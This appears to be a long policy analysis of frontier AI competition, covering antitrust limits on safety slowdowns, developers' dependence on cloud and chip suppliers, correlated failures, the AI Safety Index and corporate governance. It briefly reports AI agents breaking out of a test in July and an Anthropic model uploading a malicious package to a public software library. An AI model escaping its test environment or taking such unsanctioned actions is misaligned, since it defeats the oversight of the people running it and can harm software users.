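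Developers already cooperate on safety without an antitrust exemption. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit. In March 2025 the Forum announced an arrangement for its members to share information. That year OpenAI and Anthropic also ran their own safety tests on each other's models, but only on those that were already public. Neither arrangement required anyone to delay a product.

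Existing law offers much less room for a slowdown. Even the rule of reason may not help, because judges use it to weigh effects on competition rather than on public safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that bidding would encourage cheap and dangerous designs. The Supreme Court rejected this defense, reasoning that Congress had already decided in favor of competition. Developers who argued that competition makes AI dangerous would face much the same objection.

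Critics of monopoly doubt that the developers should have any exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a "ruse," though they also propose a way to structure safety talks. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks the government should regulate AI but should not leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial racing makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to go public.

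Economic logic supports these critics. Suppose four developers each spend $10 billion a year on training, mostly to keep up with one another. If they all cut this to $6 billion, none falls behind the others and each saves $4 billion, while customers get slower improvements. Developers could want such an agreement even if they didn't care about safety.

Altman welcomed the idea too, even though OpenAI was behind Anthropic, so protecting a lead can't have been his motive. He may have wanted to save money, or he may have genuinely feared an accident. Because the same agreement could both raise profits and reduce risk, the developers' support for it is weak evidence of their motives. Their views on the details would be better evidence, since a developer interested mainly in safety should be willing to let an outside body set the pace and to leave prices out of the agreement.

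### Whether the talks changed conduct

On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia signed a voluntary White House accord that President Trump called "morally binding." *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes one page of commitments to "four layers of controls and auditing," including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) gives a similar description. Neither account mentions any limit on the pace of development. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start," while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety.

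OpenAI announced many products the same day, many of them designed to let AI act more independently. It must have started work on them earlier, so they don't prove that it had refused to slow down. Altman also said that OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions." According to Basu, though, the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, and Anthropic was planning a share sale that could value it at more than $2 trillion. Both companies were making large promises to investors, which would be harder to keep if they slowed down.

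In November, Amodei returned to the subject in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and he now outlined a federal law with five elements:

- assessments of risk
- testing and audits
- embedded evaluators
- speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development
- rules on the overall pace of progress

He described Anthropic's own measures as voluntary and unilateral first steps toward these principles. He still opposed stopping or pausing development altogether.

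Amodei had also changed how he described the middle step of his plan. In September, he called for developers to coordinate on limits, with government support where the law made that difficult. In November, he described democratic governments and industry working together to govern the pace. A law would remove the antitrust problem, since companies that obey a legal requirement to slow down don't violate the Sherman Act. It would also answer part of the critics' objection, because Congress rather than the companies would set the limits, though the companies could still lobby over the details. Mowshowitz (2026) is generally skeptical in his review, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, but he agrees with Amodei that such a law should let states go further and should not shield developers from lawsuits over the harm they cause.

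By early December, the clearest change in behavior was that Anthropic and OpenAI had let in outside evaluators. This matters for safety, but it isn't a slowdown, and it is hard to attribute to an agreement. Anthropic had promised to admit evaluators whatever its rivals did, and OpenAI had its own reasons to do so after the July attacks. OpenAI had also paused some training on its own before the talks became public.

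Companies can also copy one another without agreeing to anything. Amodei writes that Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the employers they turned down which Anthropic safety practices attracted them, and that those employers then become much more interested in these practices. This would be competition for staff, which antitrust law encourages. The evidence is Amodei's account of his company's influence, so it may be flattering. Mowshowitz accepts that the effect is real but objects that by staying at the frontier to set an example, Anthropic also pushes its rivals to build more powerful AI faster.

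This episode gives the paradigm some support. Three developers could start working together within weeks, and their chief executives could answer one another in public within days. Twenty developers would have found this much harder. But concentration can't explain the timing, because there were about as few leading developers in 2025. The speed of progress and the shock of the July attacks were new. The paradigm's prediction is also only half fulfilled, since the firms held talks but there is no clear evidence that any developer held back a model because a rival had promised to do the same.

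The evaluators could still make a future agreement more likely to last by cutting the time needed to discover a secret training run. If that time fell from six months to one, four developers with a discount factor of 0.95 could keep an agreement that would otherwise fail. For this to work, the evaluators would have to tell rivals or a public authority what they found. Felstead lists the exchange of sensitive information between competitors among the practices that can raise antitrust concerns. Stigler's work on cartels suggests that rivals who learn enough about one another's plans to enforce a slowdown may also learn enough to keep prices high.

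## How dependence on cloud and chip suppliers affects developers

Some frontier developers buy from their competitors. Anthropic rents computing power from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceXAI, all of which also develop AI models. Several of its suppliers are also its shareholders or lenders. Links like these could change how carefully a developer tests its models even if the number of developers stayed the same.

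### Who supplies and funds whom

In January 2024 the FTC began studying three partnerships: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. According to the FTC's staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), the cloud companies had invested more than $20 billion in the partnerships and received shares, a portion of the developers' revenue, and certain rights to consultation, control and exclusivity in return. The developers also had to spend much of the money on their investors' cloud services.

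The staff took no position on whether anyone had broken the law. Ferguson (2025) supported only part of the report in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, issued days before he became the agency's chairman.

The sums are now much larger. Amazon and Google alone have put about $51 billion into Anthropic (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*). Anthropic's links to its suppliers are the best documented because it had to describe them before selling shares to the public in November 2026. The table combines Lichtenberg's figures with those in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026).

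| Supplier | What Anthropic has agreed to spend | Supplier's stake in Anthropic | Supplier's own models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion by July 2033 | 13.4% | Gemini |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion by April 2036 | 14.6% | Nova |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion by May 2033 | Some shares | Yes |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion by 2029, but either side can cancel | None known | Grok |

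Chip companies Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC also bought Anthropic shares, in a private sale alongside its public offering. Broadcom has agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion, which Anthropic can use only to pay rent on chips it leases from Broadcom. The interest is normally 9 percent a year, and Broadcom adds it to the debt instead of collecting it in cash (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*).

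OpenAI depends heavily on Microsoft, which held about 27 percent of the company after a reorganization in October 2025. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors) reports that payments to Microsoft made up about 81 percent of the cost of revenue in one set of OpenAI's accounts. Microsoft depends partly on OpenAI in turn, which brought it $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about 11 percent of its revenue, according to *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026). OpenAI can also become a shareholder in its supplier AMD, which in October 2025 gave it the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares cheaply, in stages, as it installs AMD's chips.

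Google designs its own AI chips and runs its own cloud, so it doesn't need a rival's permission or money to train a model.

### Bills that arrive whether or not a model is ready

Anthropic owes minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft even if it uses less computing power than it expected. Zinner explains that Anthropic can end its agreement with a supplier only if the supplier seriously breaches it and doesn't fix the breach.

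Commitments to pay for computing power make it more expensive to delay a release. Suppose a new model would earn $1 billion a month and use $400 million of computing power to serve its customers. A developer that rents chips by the hour loses $600 million by waiting a month, because it saves the $400 million in rent. A developer that has already promised to pay for the chips loses the full $1 billion, unless it can find another use for them.

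When a developer has more chips than it needs under long contracts, additional safety tests cost it almost nothing. But in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had too few chips. It bought $5 billion of computing power on short-term contracts, at much higher prices than it pays under its long ones, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). These purchases were one of the main reasons for the $567 million operating loss reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). When chips are this scarce, running safety tests leaves fewer of them for serving customers and training models.

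The payments are large compared with Anthropic's income. Its commitments of all kinds total $895.4 billion, though $213.8 billion is conditional or can be canceled. It expects to pay $69.8 billion in the year to September 2027. If its revenue stayed at the level of the third quarter of 2026, it would take in about $68 billion that year, so it has to grow to cover these payments and its other costs. Anthropic told investors, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" (quoted in Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). About 80 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use, and many customers can leave with little or no notice.

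Still, Anthropic is not close to missing a payment. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company had $131 billion on hand before the public share sale, enough to cover nearly two years of payments at that rate, so an extra month of testing wouldn't threaten its survival. The pressure is more likely to come from investors' expectations of growth than from the bills.

Some of the financing gives Anthropic an incentive to meet specific targets. Google agreed to provide up to $20 billion more if Anthropic met certain conditions, including revenue targets, and can postpone the part tied to those targets. Amazon agreed to provide up to $15 billion as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. Madsen's airline study suggests that managers just short of such a target may be tempted to cut corners. Anthropic says it has exceeded Google's targets in the past, but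 it blacked out the targets in the published contracts, so outsiders can't tell whether it ever came close to missing one.

The need for revenue could also make a developer slower to turn away customers. Anthropic estimates that customers who violated its usage policy accounted for 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $1.7 to $2.3 billion. The estimate shows that strict enforcement could be expensive, though many of the violations may have been harmless, and it doesn't show whether Anthropic tolerated any of them for the money.

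The computing contracts give developers a reason to hurry, but there is no public evidence that a developer has rushed a release because of its computing bill. Such evidence would be hard to obtain even if this happened often, because the developer could also have rushed the same release to stay ahead of its rivals.

### What investors can see and decide

Amazon and Google together own 28 percent of Anthropic but have no vote in it. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company can elect most of the board, and the seven founders jointly hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. Anthropic's suppliers therefore can't vote to replace directors who insist on a delay.

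An investor can have influence without a vote, as Microsoft showed in November 2023. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft had no seat on the board, but it offered jobs to Altman and any employees who wanted to join him, and more than 700 of about 770 threatened to leave. The board took Altman back within five days. The offer was credible partly because Microsoft already had the computing power and the rights to OpenAI's technology that the staff would have needed. The board had not accused Altman of a particular safety failure, so the episode is weak evidence about testing. But a board that wanted to stop a release for safety reasons would have to consider whether its largest supplier might make its staff a similar offer.

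Microsoft and OpenAI's partnership created an additional safety check, a joint board that was supposed to approve major releases by either company. In 2024 the New York Times reported that Microsoft, the partner with more commercial power, had tried out an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India before the board approved it. Microsoft first denied this and then confirmed it.

Suppliers also learn about the businesses of the developers they serve. Sales through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft made up about 44 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and Anthropic acknowledges that these sales let the three companies see its prices and terms. It also warned investors that the companies may "gain insight" into its computing needs that helps them compete, according to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on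 compute*. FTC staff raised a similar concern in 2025.

Renting chips from a rival could affect safety because the rival may notice a large training run months before the public sees the model, and rush its own model. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, developers take more risks when they know one another's capabilities. This is a theoretical prediction, and nobody has shown that Google or Amazon used what it learned as a supplier to decide when to release a model.

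Exclusive supply deals seem to matter less than they did. Microsoft was once OpenAI's only cloud provider, but in October 2025 it gave up even the right to match other providers' offers. Anthropic spreads its work across four kinds of chips and several clouds, using software that took years to build. A developer with several suppliers can more easily resist pressure from one that objects to a delay.

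### Whether a supplier could cut off a careless developer

A cloud company could in principle stop serving customers that refuse to test their models. Cloud companies sometimes cut off customers because of their conduct. In January 2021 Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler after sending it 98 examples of posts that encouraged violence. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for an Israeli military unit after The Guardian reported that the unit was using them for mass surveillance of Palestinians.

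Both suppliers acted after public controversy and under their general acceptable-use rules, and neither customer was a frontier developer. Published accounts of Anthropic's contracts describe conditions on revenue, financing and capacity but none on testing or safeguards, though the blacked-out passages could contain some.

Of Anthropic's suppliers, SpaceXAI has the clearest power to cut it off. Their two agreements will cost Anthropic about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity. After initial periods that end in January and March 2027, either company can cancel them on 90 days' notice without giving a reason. SpaceXAI could use this power to punish recklessness, but it could just as easily use it to slow down a rival.

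The larger a supplier's financial interest in a developer, the less likely it is to supervise that developer strictly, because cutting the developer off would lose the supplier money. Cape Fear Advisors notes that Bloomberg reported Anthropic to be the unnamed customer that provided 34.5 percent of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Amazon and Google would lose both a customer and part of the value of their shares in Anthropic if they cut it off.

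A developer that lost one supplier could turn to another, so the threat of being cut off is strongest when there are few suppliers and they apply the same rules. But cloud companies that agreed among themselves not to serve a developer would risk the same kind of antitrust lawsuit as developers that agreed to slow down. A law that applied the same safety conditions to every cloud company would avoid this problem.

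### Suppliers as a point of oversight

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that a government might find it easier to supervise AI through a few suppliers than through everyone who builds models. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialized chips and a great deal of electricity, which are hard to hide. The chips are easy to count, and very few companies make them. A supplier can also withhold chips, whereas anyone can copy an algorithm or a data set.

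American export restrictions already use chips in this way, though to limit China's capabilities rather than to improve testing. The same approach could help enforce a slowdown. In the earlier cartel example, four developers could keep an agreement only if they discovered cheating within five months. A cloud company knows within days when a customer starts using tens of thousands more chips, and could tell a public authority.

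Cloud and chip suppliers have mostly resisted supervising their customers. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those that trained large models that could be used in cyberattacks. Industry groups objected that this would be burdensome and send customers to foreign competitors. In August 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, rejected proposals to build remote "kill switches" into chips, arguing that hackers would exploit them. The objection is technically serious, but Nvidia also has a commercial reason to make it, since foreign buyers may not want chips that the American government can turn off. Nvidia has been more willing to help with tracking, and by December 2025 it had built optional software that lets customers check which country their chips are in.

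Even willing suppliers can't easily tell whether a developer is using their computing power to train a dangerous model, test one or answer customers' questions, though they can measure how much it uses. Google and SpaceXAI supply themselves, so no independent supplier would be watching them. Anthropic also plans to rely less on its competitors by leasing chips in dedicated data centers that other companies will run for it. Supplier records would be most useful as a check on what embedded evaluators and developers report, since a company would find it hard to hide a training run from both its supplier and the evaluators.

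### When one fault reaches everyone

Dependence on a few suppliers can cause harm even if nobody becomes less careful. In *CyberInsecurity* (2003), Daniel Geer and colleagues argued that because nearly every personal computer ran Microsoft Windows, an attacker who found one flaw could use it almost everywhere.

To see what concentration changes, suppose 100 hospitals use AI to read scans, and each AI supplier has a 1 percent chance per year of a fault that disables its system.

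| | One supplier | Twenty suppliers, each serving five hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of hospitals affected per year | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that at least one hospital is affected | 1% | 18% |
| Chance that at least 15 hospitals are affected in the same year | 1% | 0.1% |

On average, faults affect the same number of hospitals whether 100 hospitals share one supplier or are divided evenly among twenty equally reliable ones. With twenty suppliers, faults are more common but usually small, and an affected hospital can send its scans to a neighbor. That isn't possible when a single supplier's fault disables every hospital at once. Concentration therefore matters most when the harm from 100 simultaneous failures is much more than 100 times the harm from one. A large supplier may reduce the risk by spending more on reliability. If it halved its chance of a fault, the average number of affected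 hospitals would also halve, but a fault would still disable all of them.

The right-hand column also assumes that suppliers fail independently, which is doubtful for AI. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Adding more developers may therefore protect users less than the table suggests.

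Cloud outages are easier to document than shared errors. Late on October 19, 2025, Pacific time, two parts of an automated system at Amazon's data centers in Northern Virginia interfered with each other and erased the internet address of a database service called DynamoDB. Amazon restored the address in under three hours, but other Amazon services depended on the database and kept failing until the next afternoon, more than 14 hours after the outage began. Downdetector, a website that tracks outages, received over 17 million reports about more than 3,500 companies in over 60 countries. The AI search company Perplexity was among those that went down.

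Amazon had only about 30 percent of the cloud market, and the fault began in one of its many regions, so market share was a poor guide to how far the damage spread. Many companies had placed essential services in a single region, and some depended on it without knowing. A working copy elsewhere could have protected them, but maintaining one costs money every day and it is rarely needed.

If a disaster hit TSMC, the supply of new chips would collapse, which would slow every developer except those that already had plenty. Existing chips would keep running, so hospitals and banks wouldn't lose their AI systems overnight.

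### What antitrust inquiries could change

Competition authorities in the United States and Europe are investigating several parts of the AI supply chain, as Bologa (2026), in *AI Antitrust*, describes. Nvidia faces the most scrutiny:

- The Justice Department is reviewing Nvidia's $12.9 billion purchase of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models. Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, describes the concern that Nvidia could control an important distribution point for AI.
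- An older and broader investigation of Nvidia's practices continues, according to Hess (2026), in *Nvidia under probe by US justice officials over Hugging Face acquisition*.
- The department is asking whether Nvidia arranged a deal with the chip start-up Groq to avoid a merger review. Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired its founder instead of buying the company, Stanciuc (2026), in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*, reports.
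- France's competition authority had almost finished its own investigation by July, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *France’s antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*.

In November 2025, the European Commission began investigating whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud businesses should face the obligations that EU law places on digital "gatekeepers."

Antitrust scrutiny may already have changed how Nvidia finances smaller cloud companies. Nvidia had been helping them pay for its chips, which exposed it to the risk of an antitrust suit, according to LeMagIT's *La menace d'un procès antitrust pèserait sur Nvidia* (2026). Nvidia reportedly stopped making one type of deal, in which it took a share of the cloud company's revenue, less than two months after introducing it. The Datatech Times' *Nvidia pauses AI cloud financing deals over antitrust fears* (2026) attributes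 the decision to antitrust concerns. If smaller cloud companies can't borrow elsewhere, the cloud market could become more concentrated.

Most likely remedies would do little about the pressure to release models quickly. Blocking the Hugging Face purchase would keep Nvidia from controlling how open-weight models reach users, but would not change developers' computing bills. Cheaper chips would lower those bills, but would also make it easier for new developers to compete.

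Rules on the contracts themselves could do more. If an authority limited minimum payments, a developer could delay a model without paying for idle chips. Suppliers would probably respond by charging more or building less, since they rely on those payment commitments when they borrow. Lina Khan, who opened the FTC's study, told Axios in November that the cloud companies' stakes in Anthropic create deep conflicts of interest. Making those companies sell their shares would reduce those conflicts, but they would still see much of Anthropic's business because they rent it computing power and distribute its models. A rule that kept this information from the cloud companies' own model-building teams would address the problem more directly.

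If remedies create more suppliers and customers spread their work among them, a single fault would be less likely to disable everyone. But a careless developer would also have more suppliers to choose from, and a regulator would have more companies to supervise. Authorities that judge these cases only by their effects on prices and innovation won't have to weigh that trade-off.

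## How much developers in the same market differ

Frontier developers operate in the same market. They buy chips from the same few designers, sell to many of the same customers and can try one another's models. If some of them are much more careful than others for years, market structure can't fully explain their behavior. Business strategy researchers have applied this kind of test to profits since the 1980s, and their disagreements show that it can easily mislead.

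### Industry effects and firm effects

The test divides the variation in profit into differences between industries and differences between firms in the same industry. If market structure alone determined profits, all of the variation would be between industries. Suppose two cement makers earn returns of 12 and 8 percent, and two bakeries earn 6 and 2 percent. The average of all four is 7. The squared distances of the firms from that average add up to 25 + 1 + 1 + 25 = 52. If every firm earned its industry's average, 10 percent for cement makers and 4 percent for bakeries, the total would be 4 × 9 = 36. So industry accounts for 36 ÷ 52, or 69 percent, of the variation, and differences between firms in the same industry account for the other 31 percent.

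Schmalensee (1985), in *Do markets differ much?*, studied 1,775 businesses in 242 American manufacturing industries. A business here means everything one company does in one industry, so a conglomerate counts as several. Industry explained about 20 percent of the variation in the businesses' returns in 1975. Market share explained less than 1 percent, and the parent company made no measurable difference. These results favored the older view, close to Bain's, that returns depend on the industry and very little on the firm. But they left about 80 percent of the variation unexplained.

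Rumelt (1991), in *How much does industry matter?*, used the same government data for 1974 to 1977 and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. McGahan and Porter (1997), in *How Much Does Industry Matter, Really?*, then covered most of the economy from 1981 to 1994. The table's percentages for the three studies come from Bowman and Helfat (2001), *Does Corporate Strategy Matter?*, and Misangyi, Elms and colleagues (2006), *A New Perspective on a Fundamental Debate*. The table leaves out the effect of the year and the overlap between industry and parent company.

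| Source of variation in profit | Published 1985 | Published 1991 | Published 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry, lasting | 19.5% (lasting and passing together) | 4.0% | 18.7% |
| Industry, passing | Included above | 5.3% | Not estimated |
| Parent company | None found | 1.6% | 4.3% |
| Individual business | 0.6% (market share only) | 44.2% | 31.7% |
| Unexplained | About 80% | 44.8% | 48.4% |

Much of the disagreement comes from how many years of data each researcher had. If the two cement makers swap places next year, the gap between them was luck, but a researcher with one year of data can't know that. Furman (2000), in *Does Industry Matter Differently in Different Places?*, explains that Schmalensee, who had only one year, therefore used market share as a stand-in for whatever made a business special. Rumelt had four years, so he could estimate each business's lasting advantage directly,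 and he found that these advantages were large. Their estimates of industry effects were closer than the table suggests. When Rumelt left out the smallest businesses, as Schmalensee had, lasting and temporary industry effects together came to about 16 percent.

McGahan and Porter found a larger industry effect partly because they looked beyond manufacturing, where industry matters less than in most services. Estimates also depend on the statistical method. In Rumelt's data, the parent company explains 1.6 percent of the variation by one method and 11.6 percent by another.

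*How Much Do Industry, Corporation, and Business Matter, Really?* (Vanneste, 2017) combined 18 samples from 16 studies. On average, industry explained 8 percent of the variation in profit, the parent company 14 percent and the individual business 36 percent. Vanneste also showed that adding up squares, as in the cement example, can give misleading shares. In a simulation where industry and business mattered equally, this method attributed 51 percent of the variation to industry and 19 percent to business when each industry had two businesses. With 167 businesses per industry, it attributed 33 percent to industry and 38 percent to business.

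Amel and Froeb (1991), in *Do Firms Differ Much?*, had data better suited to the question because they could observe the same companies in several markets. They studied Texas holding companies that each owned several banks and found that a bank's profits depended more on which company owned it than on which local market it served.

Companies in the same market differ, and the differences last. This is strong evidence against the strictest version of the paradigm, though Bain mostly made claims about averages. Industry still matters, and Misangyi and colleagues found that an industry's concentration affects its businesses' returns. A large business effect also doesn't prove that managers' choices are responsible. Bowman and Helfat point out that the effect includes a business's history and habits, which managers may be unable to change.

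### The AI Safety Index

For AI, the nearest thing to a profit rate for safety conduct is a set of grades. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) comes from a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The summer 2026 edition, its fourth, covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas:

- risk assessment, such as tests for dangerous abilities
- current harms, including safety benchmarks and real incidents
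- published safety frameworks
- existential safety, meaning preparation for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities
- governance and accountability
- information sharing

The institute's staff collected public evidence up to June 3, 2026, and sent each company a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, deciding for themselves how much each indicator mattered. The institute averaged their grades on a scale where an A counts as 4 and an F as 0.

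| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 |

The spread is wide, and national law doesn't explain most of it. The five American companies alone range from 2.66 to 0.65. If we treat home regions like the industries in the cement example, 53 percent of the variation is between the United States, China and Europe, and 47 percent is within them. But sorting nine companies at random into groups of five, three and one would put 25 percent between the groups on average, and Europe's group is a single company. Vanneste warned about this kind of distortion.

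The grades have not moved closer together either. IEEE Spectrum, quoted in the forum post *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, reported that Anthropic got a C in the first edition and the five other companies got a D+ or lower. A year later, according to *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), the institute announced that the top performers were widening the gap. Between that edition and the latest, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Comparisons over time are rough because the latest edition added one panelist and two indicators, on major incidents and military use.

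None of the leaders, however, got more than a D+ for existential safety. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports the reviewers' finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. A shared cause such as competition is more plausible when four quite different companies move in the same direction, although they may also have found the old promises impractical.

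### What graded documents can reveal

The index measures what companies disclose better than what they do. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and often can't tell poor practice from poor transparency. It has almost no information on some important practices, such as spending to prevent model theft. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) adds that the scores don't certify how safely any particular model performs in use.

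Some of the indicators also give credit for cooperating with the institute. One covers whether a company completed the survey, and another whether it endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, which the institute organized. xAI returned the survey for earlier editions but not for this one, so part of its fall may reflect the missing survey rather than less careful work. But the reviewers also found no sign of a meaningful safety team there.

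Where the reviewers could compare companies' documents with their behavior, the two often differed. For example, they thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable on paper but marked Meta down for enforcing an agreement that barred criticism of the company. More worryingly, OpenAI led the risk assessment category on evidence gathered just before its agents broke out of a test in July, so a good grade for testing didn't mean that the tests were safe. OpenAI may have run such a risky evaluation because its testing was broad.

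The index is therefore decent evidence that developers differ in what they publish and promise. Decisions that required them to give something up can help show that they differ in practice.

### Different choices under similar pressure

The clearest contrast is in how Anthropic and xAI responded to much the same buyer, the US military. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's model. Anthropic refused because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. xAI committed itself to military work "without ideological constraints," according to the Future of Life Institute. Yet here too developers moved in the same direction, as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all abandoned earlier bans on military use between 2024 and 2026.

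In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to sell its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public. The model could find unknown flaws in nearly every major operating system and browser and write working attacks that exploited them, in some cases for less than $50 a run. Anthropic gave it only to selected organizations, which used it to secure their own software. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI judged that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was less clear.

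This was a real restriction, but no rival was selling a comparable model at the time, so Anthropic risked losing fewer customers than it would have in a close race. By the time others caught up, the government had become involved. In June, Anthropic publicly released a safeguarded version, Fable 5, and within days the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI then limited its first preview of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request. Similar restrictions at the two companies after June are therefore weak evidence of what either would have chosen without government involvement.

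The Chinese developer Moonshot publishes its models' weights, so it can't monitor users or withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The previous model had scored 33 percent, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement. The new model was still far more capable of attacks than the old one, but Moonshot accepted a lower score on a test that some customers care about. The index gave the three Chinese companies it covers a D- or an F, but it doesn't cover Moonshot. Judging a country's developers by the best-known ones can therefore miss careful decisions by others.

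Anthropic's most recent decision was to delay pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data. Amodei announced the delay in his November 30 essay proposing a federal law. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, quotes his reasons, which were to improve "the security guarding its model weights and the quality of its alignment." Alignment here means how reliably the model behaves as intended. Amodei said no specific incident had prompted the delay.

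Anthropic took several other steps at the same time:

- It moved more than 100 technical employees from building more capable models to projects such as alignment.
- It will wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones, according to Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*.
- It postponed some product launches, according to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* (2026).

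*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the decision as a pause in general releases. In Rojas's quotation, however, Amodei refers to the start of training, and Anthropic still sells its current models. The difference matters because starting training late can delay revenue by months without the company losing any existing customers.

Six weeks is short, but reassigning 100 specialists is a large commitment, and OpenAI's summer pauses had followed a public failure. But Anthropic had some failures too. Gangwar mentions that one of Anthropic's models uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, so "no specific incident" doesn't mean the company had nothing to react to.

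### Who controls the company

Such differences may come from a company's owners and directors. Anthropic's founders and its trust, rather than its outside investors, control the company. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Fortune, 2026) reports that the founders have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares and can do so without losing control. They lose control only if, for 90 days, fewer than three of them remain in the company that holds their votes. The founders can therefore delay a model even if other shareholders object.

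But founders also control Meta and xAI, which score 1.32 and 0.65 on the index. Founder control seems to let a company act on its founders' priorities, whatever those are, so it can't explain by itself why Anthropic scores higher. Anthropic's trust isn't a complete explanation either, because it was already in place when the company gave up its promise to pause in February 2026, and the company can amend the trust's powers.

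Older research suggests that individual leaders matter moderately. Bowman and Helfat review studies that compared companies' profits under successive chief executives. In one study of 167 American companies from 1946 to 1965, changes of chief executive were associated with 14.5 percent of the variation in return on sales. The figures in two other studies were 8.7 and 5.7 percent. Nobody can make this comparison for Anthropic, because it has had only one chief executive.

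Under OpenAI's October 2025 reorganization, a nonprofit foundation appoints the board of the for-profit company. This formally resembles Anthropic's trust, since people without a claim on the profits choose the directors. But OpenAI's executives can override the group that advises on safety, and the index's reviewers want the company to remove that power.

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a breach of trust, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." The Associated Press, in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), reports that Korbak was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside organization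 that evaluates AI models.

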